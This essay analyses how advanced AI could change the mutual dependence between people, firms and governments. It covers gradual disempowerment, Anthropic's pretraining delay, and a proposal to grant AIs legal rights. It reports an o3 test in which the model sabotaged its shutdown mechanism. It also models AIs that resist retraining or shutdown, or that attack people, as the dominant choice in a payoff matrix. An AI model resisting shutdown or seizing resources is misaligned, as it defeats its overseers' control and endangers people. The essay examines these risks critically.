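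Catalini and colleagues think firms will also need people to check AI's work and accept liability for it, and they expect pay to shift towards people who do this. They warn that the supply of such people may shrink, partly because of what they call the "Codifier's Curse", in which experienced professionals turn what they know into data that trains their replacements.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which firms can do without human customers. Machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines multiply faster than ordinary ones. If nobody can perfectly tell the two apart, the mutants spread in every stable outcome. All economic activity then consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Inspectors who could reliably identify the mutants might prevent this.

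### Six weeks without training

Training is one thing people can still withhold. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

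The delay was fairly easy to impose because nobody depended on the new model yet. Rojas points out that Anthropic's existing models stayed available. Withdrawing a model that hospitals used every day would hurt patients as well as the company, and the hospitals would probably object. People can therefore withhold an AI most easily before they rely on it.

One company can't achieve much by waiting if others carry on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable. He does want governments to block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability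 unless safety and security improve too. In Emerson's terms, such a law would turn the suppliers of training into a coalition.

### Why governments look after people

Governments and firms also need people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this need is a large part of why these institutions serve people. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, so most people have money to spend and firms compete to sell them things. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

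If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies. It could also police a city without officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. No AI would have to seek power for this to happen. Each firm or government would replace people because AI was cheaper or better, and those that didn't would fall behind. People might even grow richer while they lost influence over what the economy produced and what the state did.

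Kulveit and colleagues draw their main historical evidence from states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens, but that evidence is contested. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found in 2011 that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that developed while a state needed its people may therefore outlast that need, though Norway is only a partial test because it still needs Norwegians to staff its courts, army and oil platforms.

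Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. They supply little labour, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But they live among workers whom the state needs, and those workers expect to retire one day.

A more practical reply is that governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

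*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. One reason to doubt this is that, if the change took decades, people would spend much of that time losing jobs while they could still vote, strike and refuse to build data centres. Competition between countries would discourage any one government from giving in to this pressure, but it would not make resistance impossible.

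### Giving AI something to lose

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to create mutual need on purpose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They have in mind AIs whose goals differ from people's. Today the owner of such an AI may switch it off or retrain it at will, so it has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act first. They illustrate the danger with these payoffs:

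| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

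That calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor of *d*, as in the reputation formula, trading forever is worth

3 / (1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, and attacking pays better than any number of trades. Even if both sides are patient enough, each still does better by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that legal rights would signal people's peaceful intentions.

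The plan also requires people to have something to sell once AI is better at everything. An AI that is short of chips could repair its servers with a robot, but if controlling the robot used chip time worth $500 to it, it would rather pay a slower human technician $200. If it is short of electricity, and growing the technician's food and heating her home take more power than running the robot, it has no reason to hire her. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would then stop protecting people, since the AI would do better to take their electricity. Trade might also continue but pay people too little to live on. Farmers gave up horses that could still pull a plough once the work was worth less than their feed.

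One objection is that an AI with property could use it to gain power, like Carlier and Davidson's agent who spends her earnings on a gun. Money would also let it buy chips from any willing seller, so it would depend less on any particular person. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI strong enough to threaten people, but not strong enough to ignore them, would attack anyway if it had no rights. At worst, they argue, rights would delay the conflict. They concede that the delay could make matters worse if the AI used it to become powerful enough not to need trade. They would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also require AIs to disclose how they use computing power, and punish violations severely.

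To enforce these rules, people would have to notice violations by an AI that understood its own business far better than they did. The case for rights also depends heavily on the assumption that conflict is almost certain without them. If an AI already meant to resist its owners, rights might give it a reason to wait. But giving rights to an AI that was content to follow instructions would create a rival with its own money.

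### A servant that wants nothing

An AI servant might have no aims of its own. It would then have nothing to gain or lose, so people could not bribe or threaten it, but it would also have nothing to demand from them. Emerson wrote that power becomes visible only when one party makes a demand that the other would rather refuse. A town that gets all its water from one reservoir depends on it completely, yet the reservoir has no power over the town, while whoever controls the valve does. Power can exist without anyone using it, but only if someone could decide to use it.

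An AI that wants nothing for itself might still resist being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing its task. Hadfield and Koh mention a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. To be harmless in this respect, an AI would have to stop when told as well as lack selfish aims.

Even then, it could shape people's lives without anyone intending it to. If millions of patients followed the same AI's advice, its quirks would become medical practice. Pettit and Lovett would not call this domination, since no agent would be directing the patients, but the patients would have as little control over their treatment as if one were.

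### Whoever controls the valve

A company that owned such an AI could raise the price, change the AI's advice or cut off a town that displeased the company. The town's dependence would then give the company power, even if the AI never sought any.

An obedient AI would also free its owner from depending on other people. Weber's officials could shelve a king's decree, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firmly controlled AI systems do not take bribes, build up power of their own or defy orders on principle, which makes them attractive to governments that value control. Patel traces power to authority and trust, but an owner whose AI did the work would need much less of either. This independence matters more as developers get better at making AI obey.

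In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to entrusting so much power to the head of the company winning the race. The November delay may well have been wise. But because Anthropic's customers had no vote on it and could not have ordered it if Amodei had decided against it, on Pettit's view Amodei's restraint protects them no better than a surgeon's conscience protects her patients.

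Owners are easier to restrain than a highly capable AI would be. Courts can fine them, governments can tax or imprison them, and their employees can resign. Anthropic needed more than 100 people to agree to change jobs when it shifted work towards alignment. A company whose AI wrote the software, earned the money and guarded the building would have far fewer employees who could refuse.
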